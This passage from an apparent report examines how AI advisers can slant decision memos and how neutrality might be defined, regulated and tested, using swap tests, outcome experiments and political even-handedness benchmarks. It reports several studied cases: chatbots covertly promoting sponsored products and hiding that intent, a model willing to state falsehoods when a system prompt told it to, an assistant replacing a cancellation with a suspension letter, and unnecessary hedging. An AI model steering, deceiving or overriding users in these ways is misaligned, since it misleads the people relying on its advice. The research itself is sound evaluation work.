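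Sunstein (2024) discusses a similar standard, under which a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. He accepts that the standard sometimes leaves several options open, because people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or because the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which they judge the result. If an official would fund the programme after reading the first screening memo but refuse after reading the second, and would never regret either decision, both memos meet the standard.

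One could instead call a memo neutral if all sides accept it, which avoids the need for a theory of neutrality. But a maker of screening equipment could reject any memo that mentioned false alarms, and as Fisher and colleagues note, what seems neutral from one cultural or ideological perspective may seem biased from another. The sides might also accept a memo only because it is too vague to offend anyone, or because none of them represents the patients whose treatment the same money could have paid for.

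### Why people's choices don't settle the question

A developer might hope to avoid these disputes by trying different memos on many officials and seeing what they decide. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, show why this may not be enough. Economists usually model a choice as a selection from a set of options, *A*. Salant and Rubinstein add a frame, *f*, which is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot. The person's choice is then *c*(*A*, *f*). An observer who doesn't see the frames learns only which options the person chooses under some frame or other:

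*C*(*A*) = { *x* : *c*(*A*, *f*) = *x* for some *f* }.

In one of their examples, a person looks only at the first *n* options that come to mind and picks the best of those. Suppose two officials with opposite preferences decide this way whether to fund a programme. One notices "fund" first but prefers "don't fund", so she funds the programme if she considers only one option and refuses if she considers both. The other notices "don't fund" first but prefers "fund", so he refuses if he considers only one option and funds it if he considers both. An observer who doesn't know how many options they considered sees each official sometimes fund and sometimes refuse, and can't tell which of them favours the programme.

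Knowing how many options each official considered would solve this case, because the observer could treat the decision the official made after considering both options as the real preference. This assumes that considering more options leads to better choices, which is reasonable here but doesn't come from the record of choices. No similar assumption helps with deaths and survival, since neither description is more complete than the other. An official who funds the programme after reading about deaths but refuses after reading about survival may be overreacting to the word "deaths", or may be too easily reassured by "99.5 per cent".

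Choices can reveal nothing when advertising is heavy enough. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person gives each option a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and chooses the option with the highest result. Enough advertisements can make any option win, so the set of options the person ever chooses includes all of them.

They also warn that information relevant to a rational assessment shouldn't count as a frame. If Sher and McKenzie are right that "mortality" suggests an unusually high death rate, the choice between "mortality" and "survival" may often fall outside the model. An official who decided differently after reading each word would be responding to different information.

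The economists Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, studied whether an observer can work out which frame is better from the choices people make under different frames. Those choices contain enough information under some models of how people make decisions, but not under others. Netzer told the University of Zurich that nobody can conclusively determine whether nudging makes sense until economics, psychology and neuroscience offer a consistent way to assess it.

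Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, offer a partial solution that starts with people who choose the same thing under every frame. Suppose a ministry randomly gives each official in a large group one of two memos about a screening programme, and 60% fund it after the first memo but only 30% after the second. If nobody does the opposite of what a memo encourages, then 30% would fund the programme after either memo, 40% would refuse after either, and the remaining 30% would follow whichever memo they got. Among the 70% whose choice doesn't depend on the memo, about 43% favour funding (30 / 70).

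The choices don't reveal what the other 30% prefer. If none of them really favour funding, support in the whole group is 30%, and if all of them do, it is 60%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to framing. Goldin and Reck developed tools for studying that relationship and applied them to data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. For the screening memo, the officials whose preferences remain unknown are the ones whose decisions depend on how the AI writes the memo.

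### Approximations of neutrality

These problems are sharpest for political questions. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is impossible, partly because the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. There is no neutral midpoint, since moderate views are also political positions, and taking no position tends to help the stronger side. Nobody can reliably check for neutrality, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. AI adds technical obstacles, such as biased training data and random variation, which can make a single answer favour one side even if the model is neutral on average.

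This is a good argument against perfect neutrality, but it doesn't mean that every memo is equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues agree, and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They also accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance. They propose eight approximations of neutrality, which would affect the screening memo in different ways.

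| Approximation | What it could mean for the screening memo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The AI declines to answer | The official gets no help |
| Avoidance | The AI describes how screening works | It may frustrate the official or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The AI gives all the reasonable positions | Somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The AI takes a side and labels its lean | The lean can still persuade |
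| Uniform neutrality | Every official gets the same answer | The answer ignores relevant differences between officials |
| Reflective neutrality | The AI mirrors the official's own leaning | It may reinforce the official's bias |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leans | Officials may follow them anyway |
| Neutrality through diversity | Officials can use several AIs with different leans | Their answers may conflict or be too much to read |

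Uniform and reflective neutrality conflict. In AlgorithmWatch's test, a model gave a centre-left office and a centre-right office opposite accounts of the same evidence, which violates uniform neutrality but roughly fits reflective neutrality. Uniform neutrality seems clearly better for questions of fact. Reflecting the user is easier to defend when an official has said how many false alarms one prevented death would justify, because the AI is then applying a stated value rather than guessing the official's political identity.

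Fisher and colleagues also tested which approximations of neutrality existing models used, and first had to decide which response each kind of question deserved. They made what they describe as a subjective choice, preferring several viewpoints for questions of political opinion but direct answers for questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of the rights questions. By their standard this was unnecessary hedging, but somebody who considers those rights open to debate might call it neutral. GPT-4o matched their preferences most closely, but it also classified the answers, and human checks of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

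#### A separate standard for each kind of request

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, took this idea further. They interviewed senior experts in fields such as journalism, intelligence and law, and concluded that neutrality depends on the request as well as the answer. Their procedure first classifies the request and then applies rules for that type:

- If the user asks for an argument for one position, giving that argument is neutral and refusing is not.
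- If the question contains a false premise or loaded language, the AI should correct it without overcorrecting.
- If the user asks what somebody *should* do, the answer should present the positions in a balanced way without steering.
- If the AI says that an issue is nuanced, it has to show real complexity and not use the word as cover for a one-sided answer.

Other rules address the main problem with equal space, which is false equivalence between claims with strong evidence and claims with weak evidence. Under these rules, a one-sided memo is fine if the official asked for the best case for screening, but not if the official asked whether to fund it. This exception applies to positions the user requests, so it doesn't seem to excuse an operator's hidden instruction to favour screening. But many requests mix different types of question. "Is screening worth the money?" is partly about facts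 and partly about values, and the AI's answer could meet the standard for one but not the other.

Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts independently label about 160 answers to political questions as neutral or not. Their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge matched the final expert verdicts with a score of 0.86 out of 1. The experts agreed less on whether the answers judged not neutral leaned left, right or neither way, at 0.65, just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

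These figures show that different people can apply the rules in much the same way, which is not true of most definitions of neutrality. The rules may still not be neutral, since experts could apply a slanted rule just as consistently. When experts disagree deeply about a label, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single verdict can hide meaningful disagreement and that another equally qualified panel might reach different verdicts. They don't claim that their definitions are the best available.

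The researchers have tested the method only on political news, and they expect fields such as healthcare to need new experts and standards. A health panel, for example, would have to decide whether a memo on cancer screening should begin with deaths from one cancer or deaths from all cancers.

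## What rules could limit one-sided presentation?

The most promising rules specify what advice must contain, such as absolute numbers for every option. A reviewer can check for this content without defining neutral framing. Medicine and intelligence analysis already have rules like these, and trials show that some of them help people understand what they read. There is less evidence that they improve decisions. General demands for balance are weaker because an adviser can often satisfy them without telling the reader much.

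### Decision aids for patients

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that helps somebody choose between treatments or decide whether to have a screening test. An international collaboration maintains standards for these aids. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which 202 people from 26 countries voted on in two rounds. This version has seven criteria that material must meet to count as a decision aid, ten essential criteria for reducing biased decisions, and 54 desirable ones.

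To qualify, an aid must list the options, including doing nothing where relevant, and describe the benefits and harms of each. The essential criteria require it to present these in a balanced way, cite its evidence and report who paid for the aid. An aid about screening must also explain that a test can find disease that would never have caused problems.

*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a change to the standards needed support from 66% of voters in each of four groups: patients, health professionals, researchers and policymakers. Health professionals therefore couldn't outvote patients on what counts as balanced. Several rules that would matter for AI recommendations are desirable rather than essential, including giving both survival and death rates and using the same time frame for every option. The update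 also moved describing uncertainty from essential to desirable. That would be a poor model for AI advice, because leaving out uncertainty can easily make a weak case look strong.

The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who got usual care, and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the evidence for that result was of only moderate certainty. Regret was about the same in both groups.

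But these trials don't show that balance made the difference. Usual care could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing at all, so people without an aid often had much less to go on. To test balance, a trial would have to compare a complete aid with a slanted version of the same aid. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues say the balance requirement rests on the argument that people need a balanced presentation to make an informed decision, which is reasonable but not directly tested by the Cochrane figures.

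### Fact boxes and "fair balance"

Drug advertising shows how little a general rule can achieve. US regulations require every prescription drug advertisement to include a true statement about the drug's effectiveness. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes "effectiveness" to mean the condition the drug treats, so an advertisement can comply without giving any figure for how well the drug works. In the magazines Schwartz and Woloshin examined, only 13% of advertisements gave any data on benefit. One for Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", when the risk over four years had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%.

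The advertisements did list side effects, but a complete list can hide the important ones. An advertisement for the antipsychotic Abilify listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, alongside headaches, dizziness and nausea. In the trials, 25% of people taking the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% of those taking a placebo.

Financial regulators also rely on a broad standard. FINRA, which regulates brokers in the US, requires their communications with the public to be fair and balanced. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and a firm that emphasises possible gains must give the risks fair prominence. These rules tie each benefit to a risk, but the firm still writes the description of both. Drug advertisements carry blocks of "fair balance" text, but MM+M (2009), a medical marketing magazine, reported that consumers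 missed the information in those blocks and did better with simplified fact boxes.

Schwartz and Woloshin developed the drug facts box as an alternative. Much like the mammography fact box, it is a one-page table showing the chance of each benefit and harm with and without the drug. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes two trials, with 231 and 219 adults, in which the box replaced the usual small print. The drug names were made up but the data were real, according to Dartmouth Medicine. People who saw the box understood the drugs' benefits much better. But the small print contained less of the relevant information, so these trials can't separate the effect of the table from that of the extra facts.

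Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about a flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections, either in a table or in paragraphs. Comprehension was 0.39 standard deviations higher with the table, and the benefit appeared at every level of education and numeracy. Six weeks later, the advantage in recall was only 0.12 standard deviations. Treatment decisions were the same in both groups, but the researchers had deliberately chosen treatments with no clear best option, so better understanding gave people no obvious reason to favor one choice. A fact box about screening might therefore improve decision-makers' understanding even if it doesn't change how often they fund it.

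### Probability words and alternative views

Intelligence analysts advise officials who may already want a particular answer, so their rules are probably the closest human precedent for the memo. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, require US analysts to:

- keep the underlying information distinct from their own assumptions and judgments
- assess plausible alternative explanations and acknowledge important contrary information
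- explain the main uncertainties and, where appropriate, what would change the conclusion
- avoid shaping an assessment to support a policy.

The standards require analysts to be clear as well as balanced. Analysts must put the main message first, and they must not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

They must also use probability words with fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. If a reader thought "very unlikely" meant 1% to 15%, and the standard was 5% to 20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, so the answer scored about 53%.

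Readers scored 32% on average when they saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. A link to the official table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, raised scores much less. In an earlier climate study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened a linked table only about one time in eight.

In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought this scoring was too harsh. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60% to 75% would lose marks, although that range lies entirely within the official one. They rescored the data without this penalty and got 51% for words alone, about 60% for the linked table and 82% for ranges in brackets. The ranking hardly changed. Their *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021), a separate experiment with 1,202 people,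 found that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone. An AI memo should therefore put the number in the sentence, because a definition on another page won't help most readers.

The evidence for weighing alternatives is weaker. Many analysts learn a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they list the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. They mark where each item conflicts with a hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial with 50 analysts in which those who used the technique were no more accurate than those who didn't, and less consistent. In the paper's own experiment with 161 university students and staff, the standard grid didn't stop people from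 counting only supporting evidence. Listing the hypotheses down the side instead did reduce this.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether these techniques improved their work. In a small sample of reports, however, those that used the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This benefit is modest, but it matters if the main worry is that an adviser will show an official only one side.

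The standards are also hard to apply consistently. In *Better together*, Marcoci (2019) reports that individual raters were unreliable when they used the standards to grade 64 analytical reports, and advises using groups of at least three. So even with a detailed rule, more than one person needs to judge whether a memo complies.

### Eight rules for AI advice

Some of these professional rules transfer easily to AI. The evidence on AI persuasion suggests additional rules, because an AI system can change its wording for each reader and follow operator instructions the reader never sees.

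| Rule | Steering it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields: every serious option, counts of evidence for and against, absolute numbers and the main uncertainty | Omitting an option or an awkward result; percentages without a baseline | A slanted choice of what to analyse |
| Both versions of a gain or loss | Choosing "survival" or "mortality" for effect | Emphasis, which has no single opposite |
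| Equal depth for each serious option | A detailed case for one option and a flat mention of the rest | Options that the AI didn't treat as serious |
| The strongest case against the recommendation | A one-sided argument | A weak objection that is easy to answer |
| A ban on named techniques | False urgency, flattery, unsupported superlatives | Techniques that aren't on the list |
| Facts kept apart from the recommendation | Descriptions that argue for an option | A slanted selection of facts |
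| An open statement of the AI's lean and the values behind its advice | Value judgments that look like findings | Leans that nobody has measured |
| Separation of advice from commercial goals | An operator's instruction to favour a product | Leans from training |

Required fields work partly because they make omissions visible. If the space for "deaths without screening" is empty, a sceptical official can see that something is missing. Counts of evidence also make it harder to mislead with a few selected findings, as the adviser did in the ten-findings example.

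Equal depth should mean answering the same questions about each option, not writing the same amount, because a writer can pad a weak case to match a strong one. This would also limit active hedging, the technique most strongly associated with sponsored choices in the book experiment. If the chatbot warned that one book was slow to start, it would have to consider whether the same was true of the book it was promoting. The rule can't ensure that the chatbot considers this honestly, but it gives a reviewer answers to compare.

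The same system usually writes both a recommendation and the case against it, so it is difficult to check whether that case is the strongest one. A second system instructed to oppose the recommendation, or a person who actually disagrees with it, might do better. Either could still choose an objection that the official finds unpersuasive, and a rule can't specify in advance which objection that will be.

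A ban on named techniques is easy to write and probably helps a little. The book experiment gives a rough idea of how much. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, it presumably had to drop its more obvious techniques. People then chose sponsored books less often, but still about twice as often as they would by chance, and fewer noticed the promotion. A ban could have the same result if the developer trains a model to avoid only the listed techniques.

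Separating advice from commercial goals addresses the source of the problem. The system that writes the advice would receive no information about who pays the operator or which option is more profitable. The book experiment also shows that the separation has to include the software that ranks the options. Even with the neutral chatbot, listing sponsored books first led people to choose them slightly but significantly more often than chance. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, this increase would not have occurred if neither the chatbot nor the ranking software had received information about sponsorship.

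IPDAS treats reporting who funded a decision aid as essential, but avoiding money from a source with a stake in the choice as only desirable. For AI advice, avoiding such funding should probably take priority over disclosing it, given how little the "Sponsored" labels achieved.

#### What the office has to do

Even full compliance with rules against one-sided presentation can't show an official how the AI interpreted the question. In Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026, a chatbot gives two defensible answers about the best way to reduce traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers because that is efficient, and the other recommends more public transport because that is fairer and addresses the cause. Each could include full evidence without mentioning that the other used a different meaning of "best".

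Helming and Marsh therefore want officials to treat every answer as a first draft shaped by somebody else's choices. In their example, an official lists the people affected and the main trade-offs before opening the chatbot, then asks the question from several of those people's points of view and records what changed. A second person checks the record before the brief goes further. This takes time, and nobody seems to have tested whether it works. But officials could use it to notice that their question was too narrow, which no rule about the memo's wording would help them do.

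### The screening memo under the rules

To apply the rules to the screening memo, suppose also that the ministry could screen only the fifth of people at highest risk, that screening leads some people to have treatment they don't need, and that it costs $200 per person. Suppose too that the official wrote down in advance that preventing one death would justify up to 150 false alarms. The memo might then look like this, with letters marking where the writer still had to use judgment.

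*Part 1: Facts per 10,000 people over ten years (a)*

| Option (b) | Die of the disease (c) | Don't die of it | False alarms | Unnecessary treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 50 | 9,950 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Screen high-risk people | 45 | 9,955 | 200 | 10 | $0.4 million |
| Screen everyone | 40 | 9,960 | 1,000 | 50 | $2 million |

> Eight trials of screening everyone met the ministry's criteria (d). Five found fewer deaths from the disease and three found no clear difference. The trials were too small to show whether screening changes deaths from all causes. The main uncertainty is that no trial tested high-risk screening alone, so its figures are estimates.

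*Part 2: Advice*

> This system recommends funding screening for high-risk people only. You wrote that preventing one death would justify up to 150 false alarms. High-risk screening causes 40 for each death it prevents, but extending it to everyone causes another 160 for each further death prevented (e). If the extension prevented 6 deaths per 10,000 people instead of 5, it would meet your limit, and the system would recommend screening everyone. The strongest argument against the current recommendation is that half of the deaths screening could prevent are among the people it leaves out (f). In tests on evenly balanced cases, this system leaned toward screening, recommending it 7 times in 10. No supplier of screening equipment paid for the system or gave it instructions.

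The figures for screening everyone are the same as in the original memos, scaled up from 1,000 people to 10,000. With only the two original options, screening everyone would have been within the official's limit, since 1,000 false alarms for 10 prevented deaths is 100 per death. Adding the third option, high-risk screening, changes the result. It prevents 5 deaths with 200 false alarms, and extending screening to everyone prevents 5 more with another 800, or 160 per death, which is over the limit. Requiring the memo to include every serious option therefore matters more here than any rule about wording.

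The remaining judgments are substantial:

- (a) A longer period would probably favour screening.
- (b) Spending the same money on treatment could be a fourth option.
- (c) Deaths come before false alarms because somebody put them there. The options run down the side, as in the layout that worked better for Dhami and colleagues, although they tested hypotheses and not policies.
- (d) Different criteria for including trials could change the count of five to three.
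- (e) The recommendation uses the official's limit on false alarms and nothing else. Each further death prevented by screening everyone also means 8 unnecessary treatments and $320,000, compared with 2 treatments and $80,000 for each death prevented by high-risk screening.
- (f) Another writer might think the strongest objection is that no trial has shown fewer deaths overall.

Schwartz and Woloshin faced similar choices with their fact boxes and wrote a handbook on which trials and outcomes to use and how to present them. Seven FDA reviewers tried it out by drafting boxes. A ministry could write a handbook for AI memos and settle most of these choices before anyone knows which option they will favour. The handbook could itself be slanted, but the writer could no longer choose a different time span for each memo.

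The memo also shows that changing one estimate by a single death per 10,000 people would reverse the recommendation, and that no trial has measured this figure directly. The official might reasonably decide to pay for a trial first, which neither original memo would have suggested.

### Length, false balance and emergencies

The original memos had 38 and 57 words, while the new one has about 160 words and a table. In the Cochrane review, using a decision aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half, and people who read the aid beforehand had consultations about as long as everyone else's. That is a small burden for a patient making one important decision, but an official may read a dozen memos in a day and may pay little attention to the required fields by the tenth.

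Using the full form only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse would save attention better than moving the details behind a link, which most people wouldn't open. ODNI similarly lets agencies adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline. Someone would still have to judge which decisions are important enough, and an operator who wanted to steer the official would have a reason to call a decision routine.

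False balance is a more serious problem, because the rules themselves can cause it. If all eight trials had found no benefit, a memo with equal depth for each option and a strong case for screening could make a settled question look open. Counts of evidence help, since the official would see that no trial favoured screening. The memo could also give the probability that the opposing view is right, much as ODNI tells analysts to address the likelihood of the alternatives they discuss. But counts ignore the quality of the trials, and a probability is only useful if it is well calibrated.

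In an emergency, a balanced memo could do harm, because someone with a few minutes to choose a treatment can't also read the strongest case against it. The sepsis physicians did best when the AI named one treatment. A hospital could instead apply most of the rules before an emergency, by having a committee that includes doctors and patients' representatives compare the options, decide how to weigh the harms, and test the system for bias. During the emergency, the AI would give a direct recommendation and the main condition under which staff shouldn't follow it. The full reasoning would be available afterwards.

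This arrangement needs good testing, because nobody could have seen the crisis-line model's bias in a single call. It also needs a narrow definition of an emergency. An official who has a week to decide about screening is not in an emergency, even if the ministry is in a hurry.

### When a stated lean serves the reader better

Attempted balance can mislead if the adviser still has a lean. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better option, and that an AI recommends A in 90% of cases where A is better and in 60% of cases where B is better. A reader who knows these rates should put the probability that A is better after a recommendation of A at

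0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the AI recommends B instead, the probability that B is better is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

Advice that goes against the lean is much stronger evidence than advice that follows it. A reader who thinks the AI is balanced and is right three times in four, whichever option is better, would put both figures at 75%, and so would trust a recommendation of A too much and a recommendation of B slightly too little.

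So a stated lean is useful when its size is known as well as its direction. An official who reads only that "This system tends to favour screening" can't tell how far to discount the advice. The rate in the memo, 7 in 10 evenly balanced cases, is better but still only a rough guide, because real cases are rarely evenly balanced. The official also has to use the rate, and the response to the "Sponsored" labels suggests that many people might not.

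The argument for stating a lean is strongest on questions of value, where there may be no neutral position. If an AI states that it put fairness ahead of efficiency in recommending more public transport, the official can accept that priority or ask for advice based on a different one. A memo can also show how the recommendation depends on the value, so that the official can choose the value without guessing the AI's. In the screening example, considering only deaths and false alarms, an official who would accept fewer than 40 false alarms per prevented death should fund nothing. One who would accept between 40 and 160 should fund high-risk screening, and one who would accept more than 160 should fund screening for everyone.

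An openly one-sided case can also be more useful than a balanced summary if the official asks for it and gets an equally competent case from the other side. Each writer then has a reason to look for evidence that the other left out. The official has more to read, though, and the method works badly if one side has much better evidence but the two cases are equally well written.

On questions of fact, attempted balance is usually the better aim, particularly when the official consults only one system. An official can disagree with an AI about how much a false alarm matters, but has little use for an estimate of deaths shifted towards one option, even if it is labelled. The same is true of a commercial lean, because an equipment maker's wish to sell scanners isn't a value the official might want to adopt. The ministry should keep that lean out of the system, since a disclosure at the end of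 the memo would leave the official to work out which sentences the lean had affected.

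## How can compliance be tested when systems are trained to win approval?

Testers can swap the options in a question and see whether the AI treats them alike. This takes little effort, but it misses any slant that both answers share. Testers can also randomise which option the AI favours and measure how much people's decisions change, which catches more but needs many participants. Both tests are harder to rely on when developers reward a model for winning approval, because the model can learn to convince people without being right.

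### Exchanging the options

Suppose a hospital must choose between two invented scanners, Alder and Birch. One finds 90 of every 100 cancers and gives 80 false alarms per 1,000 people. The other finds 84 and gives 50. Either choice is defensible, so a single recommendation can't reveal a lean. A swap test could go like this:

1. Write the case with the first set of figures under Alder's name and the second under Birch's.
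2. Make a copy that exchanges the names and changes nothing else.
3. Ask for advice on each version in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't affect the other.
4. Repeat this with other cases and other wordings. List Alder first half the time, because a habit of favouring the first option would otherwise look like a preference for Alder.
5. Compare the recommendations, and then the length, caveats, stated confidence and refusals.

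Step 2 avoids the problem with AlgorithmWatch's two emails, which differed in more than one way.

If only the figures matter, the system will recommend Alder exactly once in each pair. Suppose it does so in 70 pairs out of 100, but recommends Alder both times in 27 and Birch both times in 3. Alder gets 70 + (2 × 27) = 124 of the 200 recommendations, or 62% instead of 50%. Random variation would also produce some inconsistent pairs, but it would split them about evenly between the two names. A split as lopsided as 27 to 3 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

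The wording might then look like this:

| Average over both versions | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Words describing the scanner | 61 | 60 |
| Caveats about it | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence when recommending it | 82% | 71% |
| Refusals to argue for it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Each scanner had each set of figures equally often, so the figures can't explain the differences. This system would pass a test that checked only length and refusals, although it attaches twice as many caveats to Birch. The chatbot in the book experiment similarly hedged about books without a sponsor.

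Brand names are easy to exchange because nothing else in the case depends on them. Screening and no screening are harder to exchange, since only screening causes false alarms. A tester can ask for the best case for each and compare the two, but a difference might reflect the evidence rather than a bias in the system. For example, if every trial had found no benefit, an honest case for screening would need more caveats than an honest case against it.

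### Paired prompts on political questions

Political tests have to work in this second way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that asks a model for help with opposing positions on the same issue, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another AI model grades the answers. A model's *even-handedness* score is the share of pairs in which the grader judges the two answers similarly helpful, rather than one better than the other. The grader also rates how much each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request.

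In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, compared with 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), up from 94.9% for its predecessor. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position, and only the second kind has much to do with advice.

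The scores for caveats and refusals are less useful for detecting a political lean because, according to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the evaluation averages them across the two answers in each pair. A model that hedged every conservative answer and no progressive one would score 50% for acknowledging opposing views, the same as a model that hedged half the answers on each side. The even-handedness grade might still reflect the difference, but an auditor who cares about hedging should report the hedging scores for each side separately.

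A Claude model also did the main grading, including for other Claude models. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85%. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance, and the two models' agreement was only 0.55 out of 1 after correcting for this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

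Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies can't credibly grade their own products, and that two AI models can agree that an answer is balanced when an expert would not. Their organisation builds independent evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument seems right. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, which helps because outsiders can rerun the test with a different grader.

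#### The same test in 16 languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method beyond English. Eleven models wrote passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and an AI judge graded 12,318 pairs, rating 14.5% of them uneven. The share of even-handed pairs was 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change, and above 82% on every other topic.

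The uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. All 11 models showed this imbalance, so a ministry couldn't remove it by changing supplier. Passages against a position contained more hedging in every language. Models also refused to write them 2.86 times as often as passages in support, though three models accounted for most of the refusals.

It is less clear whether the imbalance is unfair. For climate change, the supporting side argued for environmental policies, and a model might write a better case for a position because the evidence for that position is better. The overall score also depends on the judge. The share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 86% to 97% across three AI judges, although the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side benefited. A rule requiring a score of 95% would therefore need to name the judge.

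Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the same model's arguments for and against, written in the same language. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for 12%. They used one set of translated phrases, so some of the language effect may come from those translations.

Only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% was between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so an auditor who tries one prompt learns very little. An English score is also a poor guide to how the same model will advise an official in Thai.

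### What a pass can miss

A swap test compares two answers with each other and not with the facts, so it doesn't reveal omissions they share. An AI's cases for and against funding the screening programme might be equally long, confident and well argued, yet both might report deaths from the one disease and leave out deaths from all causes. Both might also leave out the option of screening only high-risk people, which changed the recommendation in the example memo. Finding these omissions requires a list of options and outcomes that somebody wrote before seeing the answers.

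A system could also argue equally well for either side on request and still recommend screening every time an official asks what to do, so the test has to include open requests for advice. Anthropic's prompts include some questions about the model's opinion, but each test covers only one reply to one short prompt, while the AI in the stock experiment made its case over at least five messages.

The system tested may also differ from the one the official uses. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness, and it lets businesses configure Claude to reflect their own perspectives. In Anthropic's September 2026 evaluation, Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than its predecessor, but also more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. A developer's general score therefore can't replace testing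 the system with the operator's actual instructions.

### Randomising the lean

An outcome test measures people's decisions instead of the AI's text. Testers randomly choose which option the AI will favour, give people the same case, and compare what they decide. The effect is the share of people who choose A when the AI favours A, minus the share who choose A when it favours B. In the coin-flip study with analysts, this difference was 72 percentage points.

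In an experiment designed for another purpose, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, each person talked to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. People were right 61.4% of the time before the conversation and 60.0% afterwards, which makes the adviser appear almost harmless.

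The results look very different when the sessions are sorted by which answer the adviser defended:

| Adviser argued for | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The random assignment changed accuracy by about 47 points, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. When the adviser argued against people's initially correct answers, about half of them switched to the wrong one.

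An outcome test like this captures every way a lean affects the decision, including ways nobody thought to measure in the text, but it still has to measure the right outcome. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people in which an assistant sometimes wrote a letter of suspension when the user's instruction was to cancel. About as many people sent a letter as without the substitution, so a measure of completed tasks showed almost no problem. But 75% sent the suspension letter, including 11 people who said they still wanted to cancel.

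#### What it costs

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs roughly

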